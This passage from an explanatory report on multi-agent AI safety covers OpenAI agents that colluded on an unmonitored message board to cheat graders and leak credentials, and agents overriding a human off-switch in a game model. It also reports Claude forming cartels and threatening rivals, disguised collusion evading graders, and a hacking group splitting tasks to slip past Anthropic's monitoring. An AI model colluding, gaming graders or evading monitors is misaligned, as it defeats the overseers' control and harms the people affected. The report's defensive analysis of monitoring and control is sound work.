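One person could not read the board fast enough to keep up, but two reading at the same time could. Reading the whole board would take about 194 hours, which five people could cover in eight-hour shifts over five days. A company that can run tens of thousands of agents can afford five readers, so the number of messages alone did not put the board beyond human oversight.

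The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each item takes ten seconds to read. About 6,000 of the items were files, some of them long, and the messages were strings of capital letters, abbreviations and agents' names, which are slow to decipher. If each item took a minute, keeping up would need about ten readers at any moment, or 30 people in three shifts. Most of those readers would be needed because the messages are hard to read.

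The agents' transcripts contain much more text. If the roughly 1,300 that METR reviewed averaged only one million tokens each, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 years of full-time work. This assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is about 20,000 tokens an hour at three words for every four tokens.

The AI agents that did most of METR's reading used about $400,000 worth of computation. OpenAI allowed them up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, they could read in just over three minutes what would take a person 30 years.

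The investigators then had a new backlog of well over a thousand pages written by their analysis agents. These pages were often hard to follow and did not always put the important findings first. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but could not rule it out. AI readers can handle the volume of material, but people still have to decide which of their reports to believe.

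### Watching without reading everything

People can oversee AI agents without reading every message, just as tax inspectors don't read every receipt. Overseers can examine a sample, set alarms, and limit what the agents can do.

Sampling works well against anything common. If a share s of the records would reveal a problem, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one of them is

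1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The part of OpenAI's software store that held the board contained about 20 million entries when the company copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these, or 6%, were the agents' messages and pieces of their files. Anyone who had looked at 50 random entries would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the agents' entries. METR estimates from a sample that more than 90% of the other entries were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

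A few minutes of looking would therefore probably have been enough, if somebody had thought to look there and recognised what they saw. Sampling is much less likely to find a rare event. A single message on 10 July announced working login details for Hugging Face, and checking a random 1% of the board's messages would have had a 1% chance of finding it.

Automated alarms can cover everything agents do, but they require a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two recent signs of growing risk and sets out plans to expand the company's monitoring of models' reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.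 It uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Automatic classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety staff.

An automated investigator placed between the classifiers and human staff can reduce the number of false alarms that staff must review. Suppose classifiers check a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. They catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag one harmless action in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,090 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. At ten minutes each, that is a day's work for 23 people. If the investigator dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps all the true ones, 140 remain and three people can handle them. This depends on the investigator's judgement, however, and METR's experience with analysis agents is a reason to check a sample of the alarms it dismisses.

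A large volume of writing makes a group of agents harder to read but easier to notice, because an alarm can work without interpreting the text. The store gained its 20 million entries in about two weeks, an average of some 60,000 an hour, and a simple count could have flagged that growth. The outage of 4 July was in effect an accidental alarm of this kind.

The group's conventions also made it easier to find later. OpenAI found nearly 1,200 relevant transcripts by searching for the store's name followed by "zz", the prefix agents put on their messages. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, one of the volunteers looking for more posts like those on the German wiki, gave the published data to his own AI agent. Axios reports that he was sharing new sites within a few hours. Both searches were quick because somebody had already found the first example.

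Limits can work even when nobody is paying attention, but a limit that nobody checks gives people a reason to stop looking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, lists containment in closed environments as the main safeguard during research, and close monitoring as a safeguard once staff start to use a model. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the July agents from one another, but that limit failed without anyone at the company noticing.

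### When each agent accepts correction and the group does not

Most checks examine one agent at a time, so they miss some problems that appear only when many agents act together. For example, one agent's requests to a shared store may look harmless even when the combined traffic from thousands of agents is enough to crash it. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only test of several interacting agents in the safety reports companies publish with their models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

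Corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, is another property that a group can lack even when every member has it. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove this in a mathematical model that builds on an earlier game with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. Both want the same thing, but the agent is unsure how good its action would be. The person knows, but sometimes chooses wrongly.

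Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, but it also risks the person blocking a good one by mistake. Let μ be the value the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that value, and β how prone the person is to error. If the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, it prefers to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent therefore defers when it is unsure and the person is reliable. When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.48 will wait and one that expects 0.6 will go ahead without asking.

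Agrawal and colleagues then take two agents that each control an advertising campaign, under one marketing manager. Launching a campaign overrides the manager's off switch. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of A's value plus 60% of B's. These are the payoffs the agents expect, with A's first:

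| | B launches | B waits | B scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Without B, A gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by launching, so it waits. The same is true of B without A, so each agent would pass if tested alone.

When both agents face this choice, they don't both wait. If B waits, A gets 0.41 by launching and 0.39 by waiting, so A launches. B then gets 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice, and both expect less from it than if both had waited. Each agent launches to prevent the manager from running only the other campaign, which it believes is bad, rather than to escape control.

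The example uses 0.49 and 0.48, but the result doesn't require agents to be so close to the limit. If each agent is as pessimistic about the other's campaign as it is hopeful about its own, the paper's formulas make a double launch an equilibrium whenever that hope exceeds 0.3. Two such agents with values between 0.3 and 0.5 would each pass the individual test and could still both launch.

The problem disappears when the value of both actions is the sum of their separate values. B's choice then adds the same amount to each of A's options, so it can't change which one A prefers, and this holds for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case a knife-edge. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign has 0.55 at stake when the other agent launches, and it stops waiting. An agent that expects only 0.1 would still wait, so a small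 departure from the sum brings the problem back in some groups but not others.

An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues has a more hopeful example, in which two countries' cyber-defence agents face a crisis. Each agent gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. An agent that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so an agent that trusts the other to wait has no reason to act. A convincing message that it will wait could therefore help. Such a message wouldn't be enough for the advertising agents, because A prefers to launch even when it is sure that B will wait.

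The model proves what can happen, but nobody has yet shown that language-model agents behave this way for these reasons. Its two agents choose at the same moment, can't talk, and know each other's beliefs exactly. The result depends on the manager sometimes making mistakes, since otherwise waiting would never be worse than launching. The model also assumes that an agent can override the off switch by acting. A switch that works whatever the agents prefer would remove the problem, which is a reason to build the switch into the computers that run them.

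### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets had to deal with fast, interacting programs long before language models. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9% on the day, and recovered most of the sudden loss within minutes.

According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, an investment firm began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The sell-off accelerated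 because the programs, each following its own rule, reacted to one another's trades.

At 2:45 and 28 seconds, an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the contracts began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which then traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

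The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the fall. In 2015 the US authorities charged a London trader whose orders they said had contributed to it. Economists still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. The exchange was able to stop the fall without knowing any of this, because it had decided in advance what kind of price movement would trigger a pause.

After the crash, regulators introduced five-minute trading halts for any large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these with price bands outside which nobody can trade, and lowered the market-wide fall that triggers a general halt. In March 2020, general halts stopped trading four times, for 15 minutes each. Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts hit individual shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose components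 had stopped trading.

Trading on an exchange is much easier to oversee than a company's AI agents, because a price is a single number and everyone can see when it has moved too far. No such number summarised what the agents on the message board were doing, although counts of messages, requests or newly active agents could serve as rough substitutes. A company also cannot undo the exposure of a stolen password the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

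Just as every trade passes through the exchange, every step an agent takes requires output from a model, so the company that runs the model has a natural place to stop the agent.

### Stopping in 35 seconds

OpenAI has now built a stop of that kind. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on its research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, it works like this:

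1. A monitor flags a job and sends its identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks for model output, the computer that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the computer refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check uses stored answers that take time to update. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers reject every request until it is working again. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements.

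At the message board's average rate, agents would have posted about six messages in 35 seconds. But the clock starts only when somebody, or some program, decides to intervene. The full response time is

T = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

In July, noticing took more than eleven days. If stopping the agents had then taken an hour, cutting that hour to 35 seconds would have shortened the total time by less than half a percent.

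Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports a later and much shorter incident, in which an agent reached the internet from a closed training environment in September and ran for two and a half hours. A 35-second stop would have prevented most of what followed if staff knew within minutes and struggled to shut the agent down, but it would have made almost no difference if they were unaware of the agent for nearly all of that time. Either way, cutting off an agent's output doesn't recover data it has already copied or repair a computer it has already changed.

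Stopping agents quickly can still partly make up for noticing problems slowly, because it lets people act on weaker evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitors can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk. Suppose a needless pause wastes $1,000 of computing time, while a real incident does $1 million of damage if the job keeps running while a person investigates. Pausing first is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above one in a thousand, and people can take as long as they need to investigate while the agents wait.

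## How training and rules change group behaviour

Pausing agents stops a group that may already be misbehaving, but developers can also make misbehaviour less likely by changing how they train agents or the rules of the environment the agents share. Training affects what an agent tends to do wherever it runs, while a rule built into an environment works only there. However, such a rule can hold even when the agents would benefit from breaking it.

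### What training rewards

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of early multi-agent products relied more on written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes a research tool whose prompt fixed the number of subagents and their roles. Epoch AI predicted that companies would train models to make these choices themselves, because an agent that has seen the task has more information about it than the person who wrote the prompt.

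What such training teaches depends on what it rewards:

| What earns a reward | What it encourages | The failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an orchestrator's requests | Accepting work from other agents | Deferring to agents that have no authority |
| The team's shared result | Helping wherever help is useful | Leaving the work to others |
| An agent's own contribution | Doing work that a grader can see | Exaggerating it, or hiding it from teammates |
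| Doing better than competitors | Bargaining hard and resisting tricks | Lying, cartels and attacks on rivals |

A shared reward gives an idle agent the same score as the agent that did most of the work. It also slows learning. If ten agents contribute independently to a score, and their contributions vary equally between attempts, the variance of the team's score is ten times that of one agent's contribution. It therefore takes about ten times as many attempts to tell whether a change in that agent's behaviour helped.

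Developers could instead score each agent by how much worse the team would have done without it. But if two agents find the same security flaw, the team would still have found it without one of them, so both score zero for it. An agent with a good search method would then do better by keeping it secret, because a teammate that copied the method might find the same flaws. Anderson expects rewards for individual contribution to lead to free-riding, false claims of credit and agents that disguise their work so that others can't take it. Anderson infers this from the incentives and gives no case in which it has happened.

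### Why OpenAI's agents took orders from strangers

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another. During training, a subagent gets its task in a message from another agent and earns a reward for carrying it out. If the sender always has the right to assign work, the subagent never learns to check that right. On the message board, an assignment from a stranger looked much like one from an orchestrator, and many agents accepted work from a coordinator that nobody had appointed.

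The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI arrived at it after the fact. Deference also can't explain everything the agents did. In METR's sample of agents that joined the attack, nearly all sought information about the grader or access to it, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Subagent training may therefore have done more to organise the attack than to motivate it. To test the effect of subagent training directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them on subagent tasks, and then send both the same assignments from an unknown peer.

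Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also left help for unknown peers, though on a much smaller scale. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents similarly, and argues that confirming this would show how readily the behaviour emerges from different kinds of training. If subagent training is the main cause, developers know what to change. It would be more worrying if agents had learned to seek allies as a general strategy for scoring well on hard tasks, because almost any demanding training could then teach the behaviour.

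Subagent training may also make agents harder to oversee. When messages count against a limited token budget, training favours short messages, which people may find hard to read. The terse messages on OpenAI's board fit this idea but don't establish where the style came from.

Group behaviour can also affect later training. Some OpenAI models had already used a message board while they were being trained, and accounts of the Hugging Face incident will almost certainly end up in the text used to train later models. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could make each new generation of models more inclined to form such groups.

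### Removing the training that caused trouble

The best evidence that training affects how agents treat one another comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where Claude formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anderson reports that this behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left out Claude's business training and its training to resist hostile agents.

This is close to an experiment, because Anthropic removed a suspected cause and the behaviour changed. But successive models usually differ in several ways, so other differences may have contributed. Leaving out the training probably reduced the misconduct, though Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 join some cartels.

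Removing an agent's training against hostile agents could make the agent easier to cheat. But Anderson suggests that keeping the training may make the agent less willing to accept correction from people, because it has learned not to let others divert it.

An obvious alternative is to keep the training and add a second grader that penalises bad conduct. Suppose an honest strategy earns 10 points and a cartel earns 15, and the new grader takes away 20 points whenever it detects a cartel:

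| Strategy | Earnings | Chance of detection | Average after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest selling | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Open cartel | 15 | 50% | 5 |
| Disguised cartel | 15 | 10% | 13 |

The penalty makes the open cartel a bad strategy, but the disguised one still scores highest, so training will favour it if the model tries it. Anderson warns that agents could even learn to hide messages inside harmless-looking text. To prevent this, the grader has to catch disguised cartels more than a quarter of the time, or the task has to stop rewarding collusion.

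### Do the remedies work against one another?

Anderson argues that reducing miscoordination, conflict and collusion can require opposite changes. Agents that readily cooperate are useful on a large project, but they may be quick to collude. An agent that sticks to its own task is harder for a rogue group to recruit, but if it is too determined, it may sabotage whoever gets in its way. An agent that has learned to resist exploitation may start conflicts it could have avoided.

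Every failure in this argument has occurred. OpenAI's agents colluded when they were supposed to work alone, and Anthropic's turf-war agents attacked one another because they pursued their instructions too single-mindedly. The claim that fixing one failure makes another worse is mostly conjecture. Testing it would require training one model in several ways and measuring all three failures in each version. The closest evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents seems to have made Claude hostile. Anderson also calls the claims about OpenAI's agents somewhat speculative, because it was not yet clear how much alignment training the models had received.

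Some of these trade-offs may be avoidable. An agent that accepts 90% of all assignments will accept them from a rogue peer as often as from its own orchestrator. If it can tell who sent each one, it can accept all the orchestrator's assignments and refuse all the peer's. But training can't teach an agent to recognise its orchestrator if anyone can post under the orchestrator's name, so the environment has to provide a way to verify the sender.

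Anthropic concludes from its experiments that making agents more intelligent, or aligning each one separately, doesn't automatically make them coordinate well. It calls for work on the environments where agents meet as well as on the agents. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law likewise argue that safety will depend on the world that agents share.

### Two teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem

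Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is a detailed example of how the environment affects a large team. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and two teams succeeded:

| | First proof | Second proof |
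|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days in August 2026 | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |
| Direction from people during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | None |
| Shared workspace | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | A general-purpose database and a code repository |

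Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the first team little direction. His mathematical input consisted of occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The early attempts nevertheless failed because the agents lost track of the project. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate, still came from these attempts. Besides the shared graph of statements, the Prove2Me platform kept a plain-language description of each one, so agents could search for results to reuse.

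Agents on the platform still made mistakes, but other agents caught many of them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false statement because it had argued that a case would work out instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had spent time on a proof. The agents were also poor at estimating effort. One estimated that a step would take days, although it depended on a theorem that the project rated at months. Another step, rated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes.

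The second team got no such platform. Martin reports that Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and some results from the earlier proof. During the run, the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue. Every agent had its own branch of the code and submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where an automatic grader checked them.

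Hardware was a problem before the team reached this size. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because they used up the memory, disk space or processors. Anthropic then gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

Anthropic combined several safeguards, because it considers no single one sufficient to contain a team of agents:

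1. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access.
2. All traffic out of the sandbox went through a gateway, which connected the agent to its model, the database and the code repository.
3. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
4. A separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions afterwards.

The database helped with oversight as well as the proof. OpenAI's agents had turned a software store into a message board that nobody was watching. Anthropic's agents had an approved place to write, so they had less reason to look for another, and people knew where to find their notes.

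Checking commands one at a time can miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking steps. Anderson describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, got past Anthropic's monitoring by using Claude to split an espionage campaign into such steps and giving them to separate subagents. Anderson also cites a finding by Makins and colleagues that monitors miss attacks of this kind when they read each agent's record separately. A monitor for a team of agents therefore has to examine their actions together.

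The Fermat runs took place under close to ideal conditions for cooperation. All the agents had the same goal, no agent gained from another's failure, and a computer could check every proof. The runs therefore provide good evidence about preventing miscoordination but little about conflict or collusion.

### Identity and reputation

Agents that expect never to meet again have little reason to keep promises. People partly solve this problem with reputations, but Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

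Reputation deters cheating only if an agent can't easily discard a bad record. Suppose an agent can gain $30 by cheating a customer, but the bad record would cost it $100 in future business. It does better by staying honest, unless it can return under a new name for free. A refundable deposit of $50 for each new name would make cheating unprofitable again, but it would also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it. Since a company can copy an agent at will, the record should be attached to the principal as well as the agent.

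OpenAI's agents accidentally tested the use of identity when they began to sign their messages, and at least one recipient apparently acted on a message without verifying its signature. Signatures have to be checked automatically, or they may just make false messages look more convincing. The signatures also didn't give the agents a reputation for honesty, which would have required someone to keep a record of broken promises as well.

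A reputation system that helps agents keep honest bargains can also help cartels, because sellers can use it to identify which seller broke the last price agreement and exclude that seller from the next one.

### Owners and quotas

Clear ownership prevents agents from overwriting one another's work. In the turf war, three agents were each able and instructed to replace the same running program. The Fermat teams had separate files or branches, so an agent could finish its proof without changing anybody else's.

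The first Fermat proof also gives a rough measure of the duplication. Anthropic quotes Claude's assessment that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines are copies. Anthropic did not run the same project with shared files, so some of the repetition might have occurred anyway. The copies do little harm in a proof that only a computer has to check, but in a program that people maintain, someone would have to correct the same error in every copy.

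Ownership is harder to arrange for something that everyone needs at once, such as a busy server. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents flooded a shared system with requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how often to send requests, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motivations and the model's willingness to cooperate. A limit enforced by the server doesn't depend on any of these. If the server also keeps each agent's place in the queue, an agent gains nothing by asking again.

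A fixed quota can waste capacity. Suppose a server handles 60 requests a minute and divides them equally among 100 agents. If only 20 of the agents have work, they can use 12 requests a minute and the other 48 go unused. Letting all the agents draw on one allowance avoids this waste, but they may fight over it. The Mythos 5 agents that shut one another down while solving mathematics problems shared an allowance of this kind. A compromise is to guarantee each agent a small quota and lend out the rest.

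### Arbiters and different models

Groups also need a way to settle disputes about whose work is correct. Anthropic's search for software flaws relied on a separate arbiter agent, but it was not also run without one, so the experiment can't show how much the arbiter helped. An arbiter takes time and can become a bottleneck. If it runs on the same model as the other agents, it may make the same mistakes.

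A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. The chance that both miss the same action is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two independent monitors both miss 1% of harmful actions. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, and if they always make the same errors, the second monitor adds nothing.

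Anderson therefore recommends never running a monitor on the same model as the agents it watches, and ideally choosing one from a different model family. Companies usually follow the first recommendation but seldom the second. A company that followed both might have to show its internal records to a competitor's model or rely on a weaker one. Anderson's advice is based on how agents behaved in the incidents, and Anderson reports no trial comparing monitors that match the agents with monitors that differ from them.

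If sharing a model helped OpenAI's agents understand one another's terse messages, working agents built on different models might need longer messages and stricter formats to work together as smoothly.

When a computer can check the work, the second opinion doesn't have to come from a language model, though few kinds of work can be tested as strictly as a formal proof. For the first Fermat proof, Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately. Anthropic then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, assembled them into a single project and ran two external checking programs, one of them an independent version of Lean's core.

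### Borrowing from competition law

Some of the methods governments use against human cartels could apply to agents. The simplest is to stop competitors from talking, but the agents in Anthropic's pricing game still matched prices through the public listings when they could not talk.

A market could go further by showing prices to customers but hiding them from rival sellers for a time. A cartel depends on detecting a price cut quickly. If the others take k days to notice, the seller that cut its price takes the whole profit on each of those days, and the earlier condition for a stable cartel of n sellers becomes

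δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, the right-hand side is about 0.67. If δ, the weight a seller puts on the next day, is 0.8, the cartel survives a one-day delay but collapses with a two-day delay, because 0.8² is only 0.64.

Hiding prices works much less well against patient sellers. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the same cartel would survive any delay shorter than about four years. Hidden prices would therefore help mainly in markets that may soon close. Sellers can also pose as customers to see the prices, or guess from a fall in their sales that someone has undercut them.

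Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union also reward informers: the first member of a cartel to confess can often escape punishment. A marketplace for agents could pay for evidence instead. In the earlier example of three sellers with δ = 0.8, the cartel was worth $200 to each member and undercutting was worth $120. A payment above $80 would make undercutting the others and reporting them more profitable than staying in the cartel.

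Anthropic's pricing game included no such payment, so it can't show whether agents would respond to one. An agent has a reason to report only if the payment counts towards its goal, and a generous payment might tempt agents to start a cartel just to report it. An agent also has no money or liberty of its own to lose, so the principal would have to pay any fine. The principal may not have known about the cartel, but it can choose a different agent or change the agent's instructions.

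### Referring a clash to a person

When two agents have contradictory instructions, they can't work out which one should take priority just by negotiating better. In many of the turf-war runs that ended in a truce, the agents asked a person to step in, but often after they had sabotaged one another. A rule could require them to stop and ask a person as soon as they discover the contradiction. Anthropic's experiment did not compare groups with and without such a rule.

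The main drawback of having agents ask people questions is the attention it takes. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that they gave each request less attention the more of them they saw. If 1,000 agents each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes a person two minutes, keeping up requires at least 33 people. If the agents ask only about contradictory instructions, and those account for one question in 500, one person gets two questions an hour and has time to consider both properly.

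Agents also have to put the question to someone who can decide it. In the turf war, each of the three users would only have repeated their own instruction, so the agents needed someone with authority over the whole program. Agents that work for different companies may have no such person above them, in which case their principals would have to negotiate with each other.
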